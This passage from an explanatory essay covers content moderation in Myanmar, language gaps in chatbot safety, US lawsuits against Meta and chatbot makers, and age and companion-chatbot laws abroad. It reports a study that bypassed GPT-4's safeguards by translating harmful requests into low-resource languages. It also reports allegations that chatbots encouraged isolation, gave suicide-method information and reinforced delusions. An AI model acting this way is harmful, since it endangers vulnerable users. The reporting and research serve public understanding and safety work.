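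Money alone does not explain Myanmar, though. Reuters found that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher wage, 100 of them would have cost:

100 × $1,000 × 12 = $1.2 million a year

Offices and managers would add to that cost, but Facebook made a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017, and it could have afforded the reviewers many times over in 2014. More likely, nobody with the power to hire them treated a small, unprofitable market as urgent until Myanmar became a scandal in the United States.

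Facebook's problems with moderating hate speech in Myanmar have continued since the scandal. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts for a month each. In that time 132 disappeared, removed either by Facebook or by the people who posted them. The researchers reported the other 100, and Facebook took down three. Appeals removed 13 more, which left 84 online, or 36% of the original posts. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, which suggests that software may have closed some complaints without anyone assessing them. The sample is not representative, and the group itself decided what counted as hateful. Still, Facebook rejected nearly all of these reports, even though its language software is far better than it was in 2014.

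### Does generative AI repeat the pattern?

Companies can also extend chatbots to new countries at little cost. Appel argued in 2024 that AI startups were even more focused on the United States than social media companies were, and warned that the startups might neglect other languages and the risk of violence in conflict regions. Measurements since then show a gap between languages, though it has narrowed in some respects.

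OpenAI's own results show large gains in answer quality. On a standard multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o got a little over 60% of questions right in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, compared with nearly 90% in English. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 80% in Yoruba and about 90% in Hindi and Spanish. The exam is translated from an American one, however, so it tests skills such as algebra in Yoruba rather than local knowledge such as how a Nigerian clinic works. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, which has 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture in 12 languages. GPT-5 scored about 35%. OpenAI had deliberately kept questions that its models tended to get wrong, so GPT-5 probably does much better on everyday questions.

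The gaps between languages have been larger in safety training. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Two years later AI safety institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two other models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and found safeguards only slightly weaker than in English. The two studies used different models and methods, so they cannot show how much the gap has narrowed.

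Evidence on users in crisis is thinner. Ryan McBain's study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide used English. A good answer also depends on where the user is, since the American crisis number, 988, is useless to a caller in Lagos. Safety research has the same bias toward English as the products. A 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language model safety, by Yong and colleagues, found that even Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English.

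Developers disclose some of their testing by language, which is more than Facebook did in 2014. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published exam scores for the same 14 non-English languages, including Yoruba and Swahili but not Burmese. Anthropic has also reported how Claude handles harmful requests in a few languages, such as Arabic, Korean and Russian. Most of these languages have many speakers, so people who use smaller languages have the least information about the risk.

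Generative AI has an advantage that Facebook lacked, because what a language model learns in one language partly carries over to others. A Burmese-speaking reviewer cannot moderate posts in Amharic, but improving a single model can help dozens of languages at once. The same models can also translate a post for a moderator, or explain to a user in Burmese how to report it. However, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others, which makes answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI reduced the number of tokens needed for several Indian languages in 2024.

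The harm in Myanmar also depended on an audience, which a private chat with an AI lacks. But generative AI could help people who speak no Burmese write convincing propaganda in the language, which a social media platform with few Burmese-speaking reviewers would then have to catch. Activists such as Schissler could warn Facebook about posts they saw, but they could not do the same for other people's private chats with an AI in a language its developer barely tests.

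### Free chatbots in India

AI companies are now spreading through phone plans, much as Facebook did in Myanmar. In 2025 three of them gave away paid subscriptions in India:

| Company | Offer | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12 months of its Pro plan | Customers of the phone company Airtel, about 360 million people |
| Google | 18 months of a premium Gemini plan | Customers of the phone company Jio with unlimited 5G |
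| OpenAI | 12 months of ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India who signed up during a promotion that began on 4 November |

The offers give people with little money access to better models and give the companies new customers who may later pay. India differs from Myanmar, where one service dominated, because Indian users can compare three chatbots and use the rest of the internet.

In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the website, which ended Facebook's Free Basics, a free bundle of selected sites, there. The rule is about the price of data, so it may not cover a free chatbot subscription.

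Indian officials have alternated between strict and light demands on AI. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. Two weeks later it dropped that requirement and asked for warnings that such models might be wrong. Guidelines in November 2025 favored existing laws over a new AI act and called for risk assessments based on harm seen in India. In February 2026 the ministry required labels on realistic AI-generated media and cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three. Three hours leaves little time for someone who knows the language to check a post, and a company without such staff may find it safest to remove whatever it is told to.

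## Who is held responsible when users are harmed?

The Rohingya women's case against Meta failed because of Section 230, as many US lawsuits over harm on social media have since the 1990s. Congress passed the law in 1996 to undo a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on its boards because it moderated them and so acted as a publisher. CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, had won a similar case, so the two rulings together gave companies a reason not to moderate.

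Section 230 applies when a company runs an online service, the lawsuit treats the company as the "publisher or speaker" of some material, and somebody else provided that material. A separate clause protects companies that remove material in good faith. Federal crimes and copyright are among the exceptions.

Courts read Section 230 broadly from the start. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company, but new advertisements kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the law protected America Online even after it knew about the posts. In 2019 another appeals court extended that protection to Facebook's recommendations, in a case brought by families of people Hamas had attacked.

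Section 230 usually ended a case before the plaintiff's lawyers could demand internal documents. This is one reason the public learned about Facebook's ranking weights from a former employee and not from a trial.

### Suing over the design

A design-defect claim is based on how a product was built, not on what users post on it. An early successful claim involved a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents alleged that young people believed Snapchat rewarded speeds above 100. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue, because Snap had built the filter and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

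Infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends, is harder to separate from users' posts, since nobody would scroll through an empty feed. Two judges in California disagreed about whether companies can be liable for it. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each disputed feature separately. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the cases in the state's courts, held that a company could be liable for harm from a feature such as infinite scroll, even though the feature works by showing people more posts.

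Appeals courts also disagree about whether platforms can be sued for what they recommend. In 2024, an appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok for recommending videos of a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. Two years later, the Ninth Circuit rejected that approach in the Rohingya case, which involved Facebook's feed. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

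### Los Angeles and New Mexico

Kuhl's view of the law allowed the first jury trial over addictive design to go ahead in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and said the apps had contributed to her depression and distorted view of her body. Her lawyers compared features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to a casino. They also showed the jury a Meta memo stating that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

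On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share was therefore $4.2 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

The companies' main defence was that their apps had not caused Kaley's harm. They pointed to records of abuse at home and to notes by her therapist, who had never named social media as a factor. But the jurors only had to find that the apps were a "substantial factor", not the only cause. The verdict does not settle the scientific dispute about social media and mental health, because social media could seriously harm one person even if its average effect is small.

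Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Meta argues that Section 230 should have ended the case because Kaley was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. If the appeals court agrees, many similar claims in California could fail. About 2,000 lawsuits were pending at the time of the verdict. It does not bind other juries, but if every case ended with the same award, the total would be:

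2,000 × $6 million = $12 billion

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, in part by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). A state suing over deception does not have to prove that Instagram made a particular child ill, so the causation defence is weaker.

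In the second phase of the case, after the jury trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, as New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains. On 6 August the judge ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Of that, $420 million is for treating young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

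Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, as PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports. But he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). KANW (2026) reported that Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limited what he could do to protect children online. Meta said it would appeal.

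### What Meta agreed to

A much larger case reached trial in Oakland that August. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to decide the case without a trial, because the sides disagreed about basic facts. Ortutay and Chan reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) that Meta put its potential penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought a penalty that large was very unlikely.

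About a week into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. On 26 August Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in its exhibits:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed yearly installments | $11,657 million |
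| The states' legal and investigation costs | $75 million |
| Separate complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $459 million |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12,191 million** |
| Ten conditional yearly installments | $5,024 million |
| **Maximum** | **$17,215 million** |

Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which explains the commonly quoted total of about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The guaranteed installments cost Meta about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta can easily afford the deal, and its rules for teenagers may matter more than the money.

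By default, teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a supervising parent can extend the limit. Time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards it. The apps will block teenagers between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging. Meta must also hide like counts by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed. Meta has about six months from the end of August to introduce the main changes.

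Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless Meta's rivals adopt equivalent rules. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years and report to a committee of attorneys general, with public summaries (Fortune, 2026). Meta admits no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still sue over their own injuries, but they cannot sue Meta for breaking the settlement.

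Meta has to pay the conditional installments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent time limits and age checks, and the most profitable of the three also makes comparable payments. The limit for teenagers would then fall to one hour per app, still with a two-hour total across Meta's platforms, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If these conditions aren't met, Meta keeps about $5 billion, but it may well lose more than that from teenagers leaving for TikTok. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the rules, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

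The settlement does not count AI chatbots as rivals. If a teenager locked out of Instagram opens a companion chatbot instead, that time does not count towards any limit, and the chatbot's maker is not a party to the settlement.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objects that time limits do not change what the recommender system shows. He compared the limits to letting teenagers have two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. Torrez has called the deal weaker than New Mexico's, although its daily limit is stricter, allowing roughly 60 hours a month compared with New Mexico's 90.

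### How many teenagers the age checks may miss

None of these rules protects a teenager whom Meta takes for an adult. The consent judgment therefore sets targets for age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Each target is the largest share of real teenagers that a method may classify as 18 or over. The table shows how many teenagers that would be for every 1,000 in each age group:

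| Method and deadline | Aged 13 to 15 | Aged 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company, within one year | 30 (3%) | 100 (10%) |
| Built by Meta, within one year | 70 (7%) | 140 (14%) |
| Built by Meta, within two years | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |

If Meta builds its own method of checking ages, up to 70 of every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15 could pass as adults after the first year without Meta missing its target. None of the time limits would apply to those users. Meta has a reason to license a method instead, because the judgment presumes it is complying if it properly uses a certified outside method.

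Teenagers may also try more than once. The judgment allows up to six attempts with the same method over two years. If a 14-year-old had a 7% chance of passing as an adult on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be:

1 − 0.93⁶ ≈ 35%

The true figure is probably lower, because software that assesses a face correctly once is likely to do so again. Still, the calculation shows why the judgment limits the number of attempts. Meta must also run further checks on supposed adults who behave like teenagers.

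These targets cover only teenagers mistaken for adults. A company could meet them by treating everyone who looks younger than 25 as a teenager, but many adults would then have to show identification or accept teen settings. The judgment takes a similarly cautious approach by requiring Meta to apply teen settings to new users whose age it has not assessed within 14 days.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

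In Florida, Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI shortly after turning 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. The lawsuit alleges that the app's characters, one of them based on *Game of Thrones*, presented themselves as real people and as a lover, and that the boy's mental health declined sharply as a result. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

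In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. The Dispatch explains that at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused the boy's death.

Conway held that the app counts as a product when a claim is about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The Ninth Circuit used this distinction in 1991, when it rejected a suit by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because the information in a book is not a product. By the same reasoning, Character.AI might be liable for failing to check users' ages but not for an opinion one of its characters expressed.

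The company argued that its chatbots' output is protected speech and that ruling otherwise could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she did let the company base a free-speech defence on its users' right to receive that output.

Google also had to stay in the case, partly because its employees had worried in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes this reasoning. He points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a court at this stage cannot consider what Google did afterwards to fix the problem.

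The case never reached a jury. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for users under 18. In October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision, and put itself up for sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

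Meta could pay billions for harm that began years earlier, but a family that wins against a small chatbot company may find little money left. If the company goes bankrupt, private lawsuits against it are normally paused, and secured lenders are usually paid before people with injury claims. It therefore matters more whether a court will also hold a large investor or partner such as Google responsible.

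### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases since

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. His parents allege that over several months it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide methods, and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened, and that the company rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o.

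OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around its safeguards. The two sides are partly describing the same conversations. A chat log is better evidence than a memory of what appeared in a feed because it records what the software wrote, but a court cannot tell from it what would have happened without the chatbot.

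Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. The defence that the user broke the terms of use would be weaker here, because Adams was not the one using ChatGPT.

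State governments have also sued. Florida filed a suit over harm from chatbots, and eight state suits followed on 14 October 2026. New Mexico's case against Meta shows that a state can sometimes win penalties against a company for misleading the public, even where a family would struggle to prove what caused a death.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's injury or death. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, and the others are still allegations. Courts have decided a few disputes about false statements. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot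 gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. Air Canada, which used the chatbot but did not make it, had argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects a company only from claims over material that someone else provided, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating material counts as a provider of it. No other user writes ChatGPT's sentences, so OpenAI has a much weaker claim to protection than Facebook has for a user's post. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have said it was not meant to cover generative AI. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman said he did not think Section 230 was even the right framework. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

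Companies may still have some protection from liability. A chatbot can quote a web page word for word, and users wrote the descriptions of many Character.AI characters. A company could argue that part of the harmful material came from the people who wrote the web page or the character description. The argument is weakest when a chatbot responds to a user's distress with sentences that nobody else has written.

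Free speech is the stronger defence. In 1988 a California court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, because the Constitution protects songs. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the same principle has barred similar claims against other media for decades and that Conway's analysis was cursory. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), the legal scholar Clay Calvert also thinks she was wrong, because a chatbot communicates in words and answers questions.

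The opposing view is that a song expresses what its writer meant to say, whereas nobody at Character.AI chose the words that Sewell Setzer read. A developer sets some rough limits, and then the chatbot is "on its own", as a critic puts it in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Even if this is right, the argument about users remains, because they may have a right to read something regardless of who or what wrote it.

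The two defences are hard to combine. Section 230 protects a company only when the content came from somebody else, which is hard to argue if the company also calls the chatbot's answer its own protected speech. The ruling against TikTok over the dangerous challenge rested on much the same reasoning.

Some design-defect claims are also harder to separate from speech when the product is a chatbot. Infinite scroll works the same way whether a feed contains recipes or insults, so a court can find it defective without judging any post. But sycophancy consists of what a chatbot says, so a court that calls it a defect is judging the chatbot's words. Claims that a company lacked age checks or failed to act on its own warnings avoid this problem. So although Section 230 is a smaller obstacle for people harmed by chatbots than it was for people harmed by social media, the free-speech defence may be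 a larger one.

### Could lawsuits make chatbots less useful?

Companies and free-speech groups warn that liability will make developers withdraw useful services. The argument is strongest for conversations about distress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million such conversations, from which 1,000 people benefit greatly and ten come to serious harm. If the company earns one cent per conversation, it makes $10,000. If just one of the ten wins as much as Kaley did, it loses $6 million. Because the company pays for the harm but receives almost none of the benefit, it would do better to refuse all million conversations, even though the chatbot helped 100 people for every person it harmed.

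An earlier change to Section 230 suggests that companies do react this way. In 2018 Congress removed the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Within days of the final vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads, including ads from people who were only looking for a date. Three years later, a government review found that prosecutors had used the criminal offence the law created only once.

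But a company sued for negligence is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. In the example above, a developer that had tested how its chatbot responds to people in crisis, and had fixed the problems it found, would have a good defence even if ten people were harmed. The danger of overreaction is greatest while nobody knows what reasonable care requires of a chatbot. Settlements prolong that uncertainty because they end cases before a court can decide the question. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a different approach in the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems.

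The risk also depends on what a lawsuit targets. If courts punished companies for every harmful sentence, companies would have reason to avoid whole subjects. Users would lose very little from a rule against companion chatbots that make them feel guilty for leaving, or from a requirement that companies act when their own software flags a child at risk. Without any liability, the harm a chatbot did to the ten people would not reduce its developer's profits, and the developer would have less reason to look for them.

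## Have the laws that followed worked, and do they fit AI?

People can sue only after someone has been hurt, so several governments also wrote rules to prevent harm. The European Union made the largest platforms study and reduce the risks they create. Britain gave companies duties of care towards their users, and Australia barred children under 16 from having social media accounts. All three laws are new. Regulators have counted fines and deleted accounts but have rarely measured whether people are better off.

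### Risk assessments in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, such as illegal content, damage to elections, and harm to minors or to users' mental health. They must then reduce the risks they find, commission independent audits, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

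The law does not say how a feed should rank posts. A platform whose software favors angry comments can keep doing so until the European Commission shows that this creates a risk the company has failed to reduce. That takes a long time because the Commission requests information, opens an investigation, issues a preliminary finding and hears the company's reply before it decides.

The first large platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the first fine came 27 months later, in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping a poor public record of its ads, and obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it imposed its largest DSA fine up to then, €550 million, on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). That fine did not concern feeds, elections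 or mental health. The Commission had already penalized Temu, another Chinese marketplace (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

Cases about the design of feeds have moved more slowly. The Commission began investigating Facebook and Instagram over addictive design in May 2024. It took until July 2026 to find that their infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations violate the Act, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. This appears to be a preliminary finding, which Meta can contest before any fine. The most the Commission can demand is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, using its 2025 revenue, that is:

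0.06 × $201 billion ≈ $12 billion

This is about as much as Meta guaranteed to pay in its settlement with US states, so the threat is serious if the Commission is willing to carry it out.

The quickest result came under the DSA, without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. 105 days after the case began, TikTok made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The DSA may work best on new products like this one, because dropping a feature that has barely launched costs a company far less than redesigning a feed that earns most of its revenue.

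### Duties of care in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act treats a platform a little like the owner of a building, who must take reasonable care that visitors do not get hurt. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that spell out what a company should do, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government proposed the law in April 2019, Parliament passed it in October 2023, and the duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025, more than six years after the proposal. Services must now keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

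Visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by almost a third within about three months of the age checks starting, according to Ofcom. Part of that fall came from people who kept visiting through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Many of these users were probably adults who did not want to show identification to a pornography site.

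Ofcom's early fines fell mainly on small companies. It fined AVS Group, which ran pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. It fined Itai Tech, whose website turned photographs of clothed people into nude images, £50,000 for the same failure. We can learn little from these cases about what a 13-year-old sees on TikTok. In June 2026, the government announced plans to bar under-16s from apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). Ministers evidently did not think the duties of care were enough, although the children's duties had been in force for less than a year, which was very little time to judge them.

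### An age limit in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the rule covers ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. The law penalizes companies but not children or parents.

Platforms have removed a large number of accounts. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reports about 4.7 million removals in the first half of December, and Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports more than 300,000 others by March. Meta (2026) reported removing more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June. Its count had doubled to 1,536,000 by 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia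 social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so five million removals amount to more than two per child. Many of the accounts were probably spare or unused, and a child who signs up again after a removal can add to the total twice. Surveys of children are more informative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, along with a parent of each, shortly before the ban or around its start, and again about three months later.

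| Survey answer | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child said those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent was unaware of the child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

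The ban therefore reduced the number of children with accounts by about a fifth, but very few stopped using the platforms. A child can watch YouTube without an account or borrow a brother's phone. The fall in accounts was clear for YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat but too small to be statistically significant for Instagram and Facebook, even though Meta had reported removing hundreds of thousands of accounts.

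Most children who kept their accounts did so without much effort. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Many (37%) said their profile already gave an age of 16 or above, while fewer said they had used a VPN or a parent's help. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, reports that some platforms that did check ages let children repeat the same test until they passed.

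Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, their offline activities or their problematic use of the internet. Opponents of the ban could take this as proof that it doesn't help, but the survey couldn't have detected a benefit. Suppose giving up social media improves a child's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for American adults. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average improvement across all children would be:

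0.044 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003 standard deviations

A survey of 803 children cannot detect an effect anywhere near that small. It also had no comparison group in a country without a ban, so the seasons and the school year could have affected the answers. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy has achieved its aims.

The more promising result is that fewer children thought those without social media were missing out. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, many students wanted TikTok gone but did not want to be the only ones to leave. A law that applies to everyone could let them leave together, which no parent can arrange alone. Parents also reported less pressure to allow what other parents allow. These changes in attitude are small and will probably fade if children notice that most of their classmates still have accounts.

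The ban also had downsides. The share of parents who did not know about their child's recent use rose from less than a quarter to a third. Some activity moved elsewhere, as more children used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. So there is no sign yet that children who lose Instagram turn to chatbots, though few had lost it.

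The government blames the companies. In June it announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October it was reportedly preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). To win, the regulator has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that children have accounts. That means analyzing what each step would have cost and how well it would have worked. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court as a limit on political expression.

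Other governments acted before the results were in. Indonesia began restricting social media for under-16s in March 2026. In June the United Arab Emirates banned it for under-15s, as Tusing (2026) reports in *UAE bans social media for under-15s*. Canada moved that month to ban it for under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *What steps have other countries taken to protect children online?* (2026). Denmark, France and Spain have worked on limits of 15 or 16. Still, more countries prefer to require safer design than to ban children outright, according to Perrino (2026) in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*.

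### The first laws for companion chatbots

New York and California passed the first US laws written for companion chatbots. Both laws define a companion chatbot by what it does, such as sustaining a humanlike relationship, so a general-purpose chatbot may qualify if people use it as a companion.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Users in crisis | The company must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | The company must have a similar procedure and publish it |
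| Reminders | The chatbot must state that it is not human at the start and every three hours | The same reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Sexual material | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from known minors |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if greater |

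The break reminder comes from the debate about screen time, and few people will ever see it. Participants in the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average. The reminder could reach the few who talk to a companion chatbot all evening, but it may not help them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argue that most users already know they are talking to software, and that reminding lonely people of this could add to their distress.

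The crisis rule fits chatbots much better, because a developer can train and test how its chatbot replies. But neither law sets a standard for how well the software must detect a crisis, so a company with a poor detector can have a written procedure and still miss most of the people who need it.

Other states are following quickly. By August 2026 their legislatures had introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The paper is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Most of these bills are not yet law, but a company that serves the whole country could end up following dozens of different definitions of a companion chatbot. Australia instead uses industry codes, which since March 2026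 have required companion chatbots to keep children out of sexual conversations and conversations that encourage self-harm.

### Two European laws for one chatbot

In Europe, ChatGPT falls under both the DSA and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the strictest DSA duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is about four years after ChatGPT's release. In October 2025, about ten months before the designation, OpenAI had already reported 120 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well over twice the threshold for designation.

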